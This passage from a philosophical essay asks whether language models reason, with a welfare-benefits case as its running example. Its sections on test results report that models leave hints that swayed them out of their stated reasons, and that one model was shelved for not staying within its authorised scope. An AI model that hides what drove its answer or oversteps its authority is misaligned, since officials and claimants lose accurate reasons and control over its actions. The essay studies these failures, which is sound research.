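A person can be reasoning even if p does not actually support q. An official who concludes that the claimant had no good cause because the list names only relatives is still reasoning, though badly, and his colleagues can blame him for it. Boghossian adopts the condition mainly to explain how people can be responsible for how well they reason, even though they are not responsible for thoughts that happen to occur to them or for the optical illusions they see.

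Several philosophers think the condition is too strict. Wright (2012) would drop it. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* objects that the condition makes inference too intellectual and does not easily account for unreflective reasoning. The condition may also lead to a regress, much like the one Kant found in applying rules. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is one more belief, the thinker apparently has to reason from the premises *and that belief* to the conclusion, which requires another taking, and so on.

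Boghossian's 2019 paper leaves open what kind of state taking is, which makes it hard to say whether a model could have it. Writing "therefore" is clearly not enough. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) propose a test that avoids the question. Someone who was sick after eating a poisoned fish dish may later feel ill at the smell of that dish. Learning that the poison was to blame does not help, but extinction (meeting the smell repeatedly without being sick) or counterconditioning (linking it to something good) does. Inferences, by contrast, can change in response to reasons. So if only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition between two thoughts, it is probably an association.

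They then consider ways to change a language model's behaviour. They classify further training on text as extinction, because a model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" stops doing so after training on enough text in which other words follow "sleep". Fine-tuning with human ratings resembles counterconditioning, because a low score discourages the output that received it. Raising the temperature setting makes the choice of tokens more random but does not target any particular transition between tokens. They conclude that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association.

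The remaining method is simply talking to the model. Suppose the official types that the rule's two examples are not a complete list, and the model changes its recommendation to "continue payment". Nobody has retrained it, and a reason seems to have changed its conclusion. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that chatting is the hardest method to classify, but they deny that it is rational influence. To support that denial, they need a reason that would not apply equally to an official who changes his mind when a colleague tells him the same thing.

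On a looser account of inference, even a purely associative system might count as inferring. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, whose view Gottlieb and colleagues discuss, treats inference as a refined kind of association. He would say that a lioness makes an inference if she has learned to attack giraffes only when they are stuck in sand. Whether a reasoning model meets Boghossian's condition remains open. That condition covers only part of the official's job. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) limits his account to reasoning with beliefs and sets aside reasoning about what to do. His condition therefore applies to the conclusion that the claimant had good cause, but not to the choice of what to do about it.

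### Inferring from a causal theory of the world

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, reserve the word "reasoning" for inference from a theory of what causes what. As Kempt and Lavie explain this view, computation only relates inputs to outputs, whereas people have causal expectations that can rule some things out as impossible. A theory can also lead people to expect something that the data do not yet support, as in Felin and Holweg's example of powered flight. Much of the evidence around 1900 suggested that people would not fly any time soon, but the Wright brothers had a theory of what flying required (lift, propulsion and steering) and ran experiments on each part.

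An official reasons causally when he asks what would have happened if the claimant had gone to her appointment instead of staying with her neighbour. The neighbour would hardly have been alone if a nurse was due within minutes, but might have died alone if nobody was coming until evening. A system that only matched the file against earlier ones could easily treat the two situations alike.

Felin and Holweg think that language models do not reason in this sense, because they learn from data without experience of the world and have no map of it from which to form expectations. Kempt and Lavie agree that the models lack such grounding, but add that if models became as reliable as causal reasoners, pointing to this difference would no longer be enough. The claim that the models have no map is also disputable, since *Language and Thought* cites some direct evidence that they work by building models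 of the world. But an internal model of a subject need not be a causal theory of it. A reasoning model may well meet this definition for some subjects and fail it for others.

### Answering for one's reasons

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "reasoning". The first is the ability to solve problems, which is what AI researchers mostly care about. The second, which goes back to Kant, presupposes a moral capacity and a capacity to take responsibility for what one decides. A system could surpass the known benchmarks for problem solving and still lack both capacities.

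In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad uses Robert Brandom's account of what answering for a reason involves to ask whether a language model that explains its answer is really giving reasons. On Brandom's view, giving a reason means undertaking a commitment. If the official writes that caring for a neighbour is never good cause, he commits himself to refusing the next such claimant. When somebody shows him that he excused a man last month for nursing a lodger, he has to withdraw the reason or explain how the cases differ. If he does neither, he is no longer entitled to rely on it.

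A model can also apologise and revise its explanation when a user challenges it. But the correction normally lasts only for that conversation, so it does not bind the model in the next claimant's case. Alexander and Simon think that someone can be held to a promise only if their identity persists over time, and they see no such identity in a language model, which runs as billions of short-lived, overlapping instances. They judge that current language models do not meet the leading criteria for being persons, which they say include reasoning in this demanding sense. Better answers alone would not change that, though a future system with a lasting identity and a moral capacity might qualify.

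### Where Kempt and Lavie part from Højer

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, defends nearly the opposite of what Kempt and Lavie assert in their title. Yet the two papers agree on a surprising amount, including that writing out steps improves a model's results and that nothing guarantees that the steps will be logical. Kempt and Lavie's argument runs roughly as follows:

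1. Reasoning is the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity.
2. One can have this ability by imitating how successful reasoners proceed, without understanding why the steps work.
3. Reasoning models imitate such steps, correct themselves by using their own output, and solve new problems in this way.
4. So their simulated reasoning is a form of reasoning, though a limited and brittle one.

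They therefore want people to stop calling these models "stochastic parrots", a label from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues for systems that string together likely words without understanding them. They point out that parrots gain no information from their own utterances, and they worry that the label leads the public to underestimate the systems and so take too few precautions.

Højer begins from dictionary-like definitions and surveys of the research literature, and argues:

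1. Reasoning is thinking about something logically and systematically in order to reach a conclusion.
2. A process is logical in this sense only if something in the system enforces logical relations between its steps.
3. Training makes a language model's probabilities match patterns in data, and neither the training nor the design of the network enforces logical relations.
4. So language models do not reason. What they do is inference in the statistician's sense, which is close to prediction.

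Højer does not state the requirement of enforcement as a separate premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

To make the claim about training precise, Højer treats the model as a *Markov kernel*, a function that assigns to each input a probability distribution over outputs. For a model with parameters θ that can take in at most L tokens, it is

κ_θ(y | x) = the probability that y comes next, given the text x

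where x is at most L tokens long and nothing before x has any effect. Logical reasoning would then appear as stability in this function. If t rewrites a text without changing its logic, the distance between κ_θ(· | x) and κ_θ(· | t(x)) should be at most some small ε. If y follows from x by a valid rule of inference, κ_θ(y | x) should be at least 1 − δ for some small δ.

Suppose the next token after a welfare file can only be "continue" or "stop", and the model gives "continue" a probability of 0.8. Someone moves the sentence about the neighbour to the end of the file, and the probability drops to 0.6. By Højer's measure, the total variation distance, the two distributions are 0.2 apart, although moving the sentence should have made no difference. The measure for conclusions needs refining, because several conclusions can follow from one text and a model cannot give each of them a probability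 near 1.

Kempt and Lavie could accept nearly all of this description, but they would reject the premise that reasoning requires something to enforce logic. That premise is hard to defend as a general requirement. Boghossian insists that bad reasoning is still reasoning, and Gottlieb and colleagues show that very different theories of inference agree on this. Højer mentions Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work on the principle that irrelevant changes should not sway a rational decision-maker, but their experiments are famous because people violate it. An official who gives the neighbour less weight because she comes up on the last page is reasoning poorly, but he is still reasoning.

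Højer could reply that people know the rules of logic and sometimes misapply them, whereas a language model has no such rules. That is a better argument, but it depends on what happens inside the network, and calling the model a Markov kernel does not reveal that. The description fits any program with a bounded input, including one that applies the laws of logic faultlessly. Gottlieb and colleagues doubt that language models infer, but they still consider it a fallacy to say that a system cannot have some cognitive capacity because it only predicts tokens. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) also criticise arguments that try to debunk the idea that language models have minds.

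Kempt and Lavie consider the possibility, which might satisfy both sides, that the written steps describe symbol manipulation that really takes place inside the network. They see little reason so far to believe it. If researchers did find such a process, the models might meet Højer's requirement after all.

### Human-like and human-level

Kempt and Lavie suggest asking whether a machine's reasoning is human-level instead of whether it is human-like. Reasoning is human-like if it works the way human reasoning does, and human-level if it does at least as well. A chess program that searches millions of positions plays far above human level, using a method no person could follow. A model that made the same mistakes as people when a question was misleadingly worded would be human-like in that respect, but this would not make its reasoning any better.

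The predictive version of premise 1 requires only human-level performance, but for the moral version it may also matter whether the model reasons like a human. The welfare office has to compare the model with a trained official. Kempt and Lavie defend the models by observing, correctly, that most people do not reason like Aristotle or Newton most of the time, but this does not show that a model performs as well as a trained official.

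### Dreyfus and Searle on what a program leaves out

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI research while teaching at MIT in the early 1960s, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that intelligence depends on know-how that nobody can turn into formal rules. People usually size up a situation and respond, and their bodies, goals and culture make some things stand out as relevant. An official who reads that the claimant was sitting with a dying woman does not consult a rule to understand why the claimant might not have stepped outside to telephone. A program built on explicit rules would need someone to state that reason, along with countless similar facts.

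The best reply to Dreyfus is that trained networks do not need those statements. A language model learns how people behave at a deathbed from texts by people who have been there, without anyone writing it down for the model. Accepting this reply still means conceding a good deal to Dreyfus, since he was attacking an approach that relied on explicit symbols and rules, and that approach did disappoint. He later considered neural networks and doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared something like our bodies, needs and desires. If this means that systems without bodies will overlook what matters in unfamiliar cases, it can be tested. The earlier finding that language models may identify new but relevant features when they apply rules counts somewhat against it.

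In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man looks up the shapes in the book and passes out the shapes it prescribes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Since a computer running a program also handles symbols only by their shape, Searle concluded that running the right program cannot be enough for understanding. His argument does not predict that machines will fail at any task.

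The strongest objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only one part of the system, like a single region of a brain, and that the whole system of man, book and paper might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the objection say that his head would then hold two sets of abilities, and that the English-speaking man would have no special insight into whether the second set amounts to understanding Chinese. This seems at least coherent, and Searle's intuition about the man does not refute it, but the objection does not show that the room understands Chinese either.

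Searle grants that the answers are good, so his argument concerns the likeness of machine reasoning to ours, not its level. If it succeeds, it may show that models do not *take* premises to support conclusions, because that seems to require understanding them. It does not affect Kempt and Lavie's definition, on which reasoning needs no understanding. It also explains why passing Turing's test does little to settle whether a machine thinks. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people who think language models have passed the test see signs of thinking, while others see none.

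### The Gödel argument and a theorem about trust

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (1989) argued that human mathematical ability exceeds that of any machine. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct, for any consistent formal system that can express enough arithmetic, a sentence that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. The system cannot prove this sentence, so the sentence is true. Lucas and Penrose held that people can see that it is true. Since a machine that proves theorems amounts to a formal system, they concluded that no such machine can match the human mind.

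People can see only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional as well. To know that the sentence itself is true, they would have to know that the system is consistent. For a system complex enough to match a human mathematician, they would in effect have to know that their own reasoning is free of contradiction, and nobody does. People also have limits like the machine's. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with a sentence to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert it. Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself.

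Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use similar ideas for a more modest theorem. It concerns systems that may answer a question or abstain from it, and it uses three strict definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people *trust* it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

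The theorem is that no system that is accurate and trusted also has human-level reasoning. The simplest version of the proof concerns programs that check other programs:

1. Let A be a system that takes in any program and outputs "well-behaved" (the program always stops), "not well-behaved" or "don't know".
2. Write a program G that runs A on G itself. If A outputs "well-behaved", G runs for ever. If A outputs anything else, G stops.
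3. If A output "well-behaved" for G, G would run for ever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that output.
4. But then G always stops, so G is in fact well-behaved.
5. Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps and conclude that G is well-behaved, which is the one thing that A cannot correctly output.

This version assumes that A always finishes and never behaves randomly. The full proof drops both assumptions by having the program inspect a record of A's run. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to deciding whether one point in a network connects to another. In the network problem, an accurate and trusted system may need a number of steps close to the size of the network, even though the answer has a short proof. They also replace accuracy with the weaker requirement of calibration, allowing each stated probability to be off by up to 0.25. For any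 calibrated system that always finishes, some program provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

The theorem avoids the usual objection to Lucas and Penrose because it assumes trust instead of claiming that people can see that the system is sound. But the human "proof" that G stops depends on that assumption, so if people are wrong to trust A, they may be wrong about G. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior overall. They acknowledge that the result concerns worst cases and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

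The theorem has little bearing on the welfare office. An official who expects the system to be wrong about one file in fifty does not trust it in the theorem's sense. The theorem's definition of human-level reasoning also covers only problems for which somebody has a provably correct solution, and nobody can prove that sitting with a dying neighbour is good cause.

### The intractability proof

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that engineers cannot build human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data. They imagine an engineer who has ideal data on how people behave in different situations, can use any learning method, and must find a program of limited size that produces suitable behaviour at least somewhat more often than chance. They prove that a practical method for this task would also solve NP-hard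 problems, for which nearly all computer scientists believe no efficient method exists. The resources required would quickly grow beyond anything available. Van Rooij and colleagues do not deny that the mind may itself be computational, but they claim that nobody can feasibly recreate it by learning from data.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in the same year that the proof assumes, without justification, that the relation between situations and behaviour in the data could be almost anything. Human behaviour has structure, he argued, and a particular learning method may suit it. The reply seems right, because a problem can be intractable in general but manageable in the cases people care about. Companies plan delivery routes every day, for example, although finding the best route is NP-hard. Kempt and Lavie argue more loosely that models which already correct their own mistakes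 probably have more capacity than such results suggest. This does not show that the models will reach human level in everything, but a model does not need to do so to decide about missed appointments for the welfare office.

### What each kind of decision needs

A machine only needs to be able to solve problems to do mathematics. Mathematicians or a proof-checking program can verify every step of a written proof, and a valid proof is no worse if the system that produced it understood nothing. The same holds for other tasks where people can check an answer without knowing how it was reached.

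A causal theory matters when a decision depends on circumstances unlike those in the records. An office that wants to know how many claimants will miss appointments next winter can extrapolate from earlier winters. But if it plans to move all appointments online, the old records may be misleading, and someone has to work out why people missed appointments.

Something like the taking condition matters when people care about the basis of a decision. Suppose an official refuses the claimant because he dislikes her surname, then writes a letter citing a lawful reason. Even if that reason would have justified a refusal, she has a complaint, because it was not his reason. She could have a similar complaint about an AI system if the reasons in its letter had nothing to do with its output. This complaint would not arise if the stated reasons had produced the output, which is less than Boghossian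 requires.

In the benefits case, problem solving and some grasp of causes may be enough to reach the right outcome. But the office is also telling a claimant that she will lose her income, and she can ask why, point to someone it treated differently, and expect it to defend the decision or change it. If answering her is part of deciding her case, the decision requires reasoning in the accountable sense, which current models lack. The model could still work out the arguments, and an official could examine them, then adopt and defend them as his own, as a minister answers for a decision that her staff prepared. On this view, premise 2 is true of the model, but it rules out only arrangements in which no official decides, or in which an official signs a decision he could not defend.

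## What tests show about the reasoning of current AI systems

If deciding about the claimant's missed appointments takes mainly problem solving and some grasp of causes, researchers can test part of premise 2, the claim that AI systems lack the capacity such decisions need. They have tested it extensively, and the results go out of date quickly. One limit that researchers announced in June 2025 also shows how hard it can be to tell what a failed test has measured.

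### The reported collapse on puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. The solver starts with n disks of different sizes on the first of three pegs and has to move them all to the third, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 moves and ten need 1,023. The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river when some of them may not be left together, and restacking blocks. The models had to write out every move. A simulator checked each one, and a single illegal move counted as failure.

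The main experiments compared versions of the same models with and without reasoning (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models), with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did about as well or better. The reasoning versions did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point, they wrote less as the puzzles got harder, although they had not reached their length limit. Putting the full solution procedure in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain level of difficulty.

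Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. He pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution when six or more pairs must cross in a boat that holds three, so the test had marked models down for not solving an unsolvable puzzle. He also argued that models chose to cut long answers short, and quoted one output saying that the pattern continued but the model would stop there. When he asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models produced it with very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

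Lawsen was right about the river puzzle, and the Apple researchers later restricted that part of their analysis to solvable sizes. They noted that most models had already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. His point about length is weaker, because by his own estimate the models had room to write out solutions for 12 or 13 disks, but most collapsed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues also found that in the eight-disk puzzle the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255, which is too early to be explained simply by models shortening their answers to save space.

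Later tests supported each side on a different puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river puzzles. The model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to rule out length as the obstacle, but the model still failed once there were about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a similar limit for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1, with no sign that the models had cut their answers short.

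Newer models may have the same weakness. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles and to models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They again found that accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell sharply on larger ones, often by more than 50%. They argue that a system that really followed an algorithm would get worse gradually, so an abrupt fall suggests that the models use brittle rules of thumb.

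That inference is doubtful, and a formula in their own paper shows why. If a solver gets each move right with probability p, the chance of getting through L moves without an error is p^L. For a solver that slips only once in a thousand moves (p = 0.999), the Tower of Hanoi then looks like this:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
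| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A solver that understood the procedure perfectly but made occasional slips would also "collapse". A person dictating the 4,095 moves for twelve disks from memory would probably fail sooner. However, occasional slips do not explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If slips occurred at a constant rate, we would not expect errors to come earlier in the longer puzzle.

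If slips are most of the problem, correcting them should remove most of the limit. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this at the AI laboratory of the company Cognizant and solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their method has three parts:

1. Split the task so that each call to the model makes a single move from the current position.
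2. Repeat the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
3. Discard any response with warning signs, such as a faulty format, because these tend to go with faulty reasoning.

If the right move has probability p and a single wrong one has the rest, the right one wins the vote with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If a model has a 99% chance of getting each move right, it would probably fail within about a hundred moves when working alone. If an answer must instead lead by four votes before it is accepted, the system chooses wrongly about once in 96 million moves and has a 99% chance of completing the whole task. Fairly small models without reasoning training were good enough. This suggests that the limit seen in 2025 had more to do with carrying out a long procedure in one go than with understanding the rules, although people had to decide in advance what counted as a step.

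By the same formula, voting helps only when the right answer is the more likely one. Suppose the welfare office's model reads "good cause" correctly in 40% of its runs on the claimant's file. If a reading needs a lead of four votes to win, the right one wins only about one time in six, even though the system would appear to the office to have checked its work carefully.

### Unfamiliar problems

Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are all over the internet, so the puzzle is a poor test of how a system handles something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test this. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached about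 30%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The standard score is fairer for comparing models, but an office would be buying the model together with the software around it, so the higher score is relevant too. Anyone who had used the March score to support premise 2, as proof that AI systems cannot cope with the unfamiliar, would have needed another argument within six months.

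### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

If the office sends the claimant a letter refusing payment, she will want to know whether the reasons in it are the ones that led to the refusal. Researchers call this property faithfulness, and they often test it with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the hint changes the answer but the model's chain of thought does not mention it, the written reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

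*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training predicted its rate better than its size did.

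The models acknowledged sycophancy hints, which suggest what somebody else thinks the answer is, 53.9% of the time, one of the lowest rates for any type of hint. A supervisor who wrote "looks like a clear stop to me" in the claimant's file would be giving such a hint. Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He thinks the models recognise the influence and suppress it. Final answers tend to be shorter than the reasoning behind them, so some of the gap may be due to brevity. In either case, the claimant would see only the letter, and the omission would mislead her.

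These rates are rough. When Young classified the same cases by three methods, the overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The improvement from DeepSeek-R1 to the newer DeepSeek model is large enough that it may be real, but the figures come from two studies that may have counted acknowledgements differently.

To find the point at which a model settles on its answer, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut its chain of thought off after each sentence and made it answer at once. Usually the model's confidence in its eventual answer jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. This often happened after 13 to 23% of the text in Google's gemma-4-26B, and after 43 to 68% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The models kept writing after that point, often in phrases that sound like second thoughts, but these rarely changed the answer.

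To check this, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered a fifth of the numbers before the turning point, and in 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers after it. Altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text still had some effect. The reasoning before the turning point seemed to matter, since the models sometimes held one or more confident guesses there and dropped them. The evidence comes from three fairly small models and questions with checkable answers. If a larger model behaves similarly on the claimant's file, a paragraph that begins "However, one should also consider the neighbour's situation" might have had no chance of changing the recommendation.

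Text can help a model reach an answer without explaining how the model reached it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses their memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. That person would write whatever helped them to continue, perhaps in private abbreviations, and much of their thinking would never reach the board. Anyone who later read the board as an explanation could easily misunderstand how the problem was solved. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) goes further and argues that researchers should by default look for a model's reasoning in its internal states.

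Wang makes an exception for systems whose answer is forced to depend on the written steps, and the office could make some use of this. One call to the model could list the claimant's reasons for each absence, and a second call, given only that list, could make the recommendation. An official would then know exactly what information the second call had, but would still have to open the file to find out what the first call had left out.

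People do not reliably report their own reasons either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. An official may also fail to notice that a colleague's remark has swayed him, though the claimant could at least question him about it, and his answers in other cases might reveal its influence. Researchers can rerun a model on the same file with the remark deleted, which nobody can do with an official who has already read it.

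### Drawing conclusions from evidence and looking for more

An official seldom has all the facts, so he has to draw a conclusion from what is in the file and decide what else to find out. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested these two abilities separately in a simple game. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, some of which have blocked buttons, and then has to say which button is the odd one out.

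The right way to update is Bayes' rule. Each button starts with a probability of 1/4. If button A shows red on the first press, its probability becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.375

A second red from A raises A's probability to about 0.52. If the first press had shown green instead, the probability would have dropped to about 0.06. The best strategy is to keep pressing the most likely available button and to name the most likely one at the end. It succeeds in 67.8% of games and fails in the rest because the evidence is sometimes misleading.

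Of the 50 participants, 46 played all 100 games. The human success rate averaged about 61%, roughly the same as that of the best language model, GPT-5 mini. To see where players lost points, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how each would have done with the same presses but a perfect final choice. Several models with extended reasoning matched or beat people at drawing the conclusion, but every model was worse than people at choosing what to press, significantly so in all but one case. Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from poor conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but reduced their losses from poor choice of evidence by only 3.0.

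At least in this game, models integrate evidence about as well as people do, which fits badly with the claim in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that greater scale and fluency bring such systems no closer to weighing evidence. The same paper is more convincing when it points out that a model starts from text, and so misses the tone of voice and facial expression that a person would take in. In an interview, the official could hear that the claimant was holding something back. A game with four buttons cannot establish whether the weakness in gathering evidence carries over to real cases. If it does, a model might read the file correctly but fail to ask whether anyone else could have sat with the neighbour. The office could reduce that risk by having an official decide what to ask and letting the model help to interpret the replies.

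### Moral dilemmas and the wording of the question

Moral questions have no agreed answers to score a model against, but researchers can still check whether its judgements depend on things that should not matter. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. Other dilemmas were about whether to break a moral rule for a better outcome. In such cases people often show omission bias, judging harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. The models showed this bias more strongly and usually favoured inaction.

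In a second experiment, most models leaned towards answering "no", a bias that the human participants did not share. The models' advice could therefore flip when the question changed from whether to do something to whether to refrain from it. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. A comparison of models before and after they were trained to be chatbots suggested that this training was the likely source.

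In the benefits case, the system might then answer "no" to both "Should we stop the payment?" and "Should we continue the payment?" An official who asked only one of these questions would not discover the contradiction. The study tested models from GPT-4o's generation, so it shows what chatbot training could do then, but current models may behave differently. Any office could easily test its own system by asking both questions about a few hundred old files and counting the contradictions. It is harder to settle this way whether omission bias is an error, because that depends partly on whether causing harm is worse than allowing it, which is disputed in ethics.

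### Reliability and keeping to the task

Averages can hide how often a system fails. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person needs for the same task. Most of the tasks are in software. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes for tasks that the model completes half the time, but only 27 minutes for tasks that it completes 80% of the time. A programmer who can run the code and try again may be happy with a tool that works half the time. But if the welfare office's files were as hard for the model as the 27-minute tasks, the office would be wrong about one claimant in five.

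Both figures have been rising fast. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the task length at 50% success at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tests cannot reliably measure lengths beyond that. The UK government's AI Security Institute calculated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the task length at 80% success was doubling about every four months. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so the gap between the two levels is not unique to machines. A benefits file may take an official half an hour, but a model's record on half-hour programming tasks does not give its error rate on such files.

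A system can also do its task well and then do something nobody asked for. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Officials overstep their authority too, which is one reason offices have separate logins and second signatures. Greater ability has not removed the problem in AI systems, since overstepping held back one of the most capable models yet built. The problem matters most in the version of the benefits case where the system decides. A model asked only to summarise a file can do little harm of this kind if it has no access to the payments database.

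### Why checkable answers are a special case

The most impressive results in this field, including the open problem in mathematics that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026, come from tasks where someone can check the answer. Checking makes an occasional success much more useful, because a mathematician can discard ninety-nine failed proofs and keep the hundredth. If the office ran the claimant's file a hundred times and got thirty recommendations to continue payment, it would have no way to tell whether those thirty were right.

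Because questions of good cause have no such check, developers have to train on ratings, which may teach a model to write what raters find convincing. Testing is difficult for the same reason. Testers can measure how often a model agrees with officials' past decisions, but if most officials treated the rule's two examples as a complete list, a model that did the same would score higher than one that noticed the neighbour. Feedback after the decision is also poor, because a claimant who is wrongly refused may be too tired or too ashamed to appeal, whereas an illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi shows up at once.

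Success in mathematics or games has some bearing on the office's work, because judging a benefits case also involves combining pieces of evidence and following a long chain of conditions, and models have become much better at both. The office can also run some tests without knowing the right answers. It can change the claimant's surname, move the mention of the neighbour to the last page, or rewrite the file in worse English, and check that the recommendation stays the same. It can also alter a fact that ought to matter, such as whether a nurse was due within minutes or not until evening, and see whether the recommendation changes. A model that fails such tests is unfit for the work. A model that passes could still be consistently wrong, for example by refusing every claimant who cared for a neighbour, and only people who have thought about what the exception is for could identify the error.

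### Forecasts

Forecasts of how far AI reasoning will improve differ by decades, partly because they concern different things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) set a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with a strong forecasting record, assuming such a system arrives before 2100. The institute has also said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute's definition is the most demanding of the three, requiring a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That would include deciding benefit claims,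 so the forecast depends on whether anyone can show that a machine does this better than most officials.

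## Whether judgement requires caring about the outcome

Suppose a system passes every test the welfare office can devise. It picks out the neighbour as the central fact, gives the same answer whatever the claimant's surname, and changes its recommendation when the nurse's timetable changes. It would still be odd to say that it cares whether the claimant can pay her rent. Some philosophers think caring about the outcome is the capacity AI systems lack, and that no test score could make up for it. They use "judgement" in the stronger sense, which requires a commitment to getting the case right.

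### Smith on reckoning and judgement

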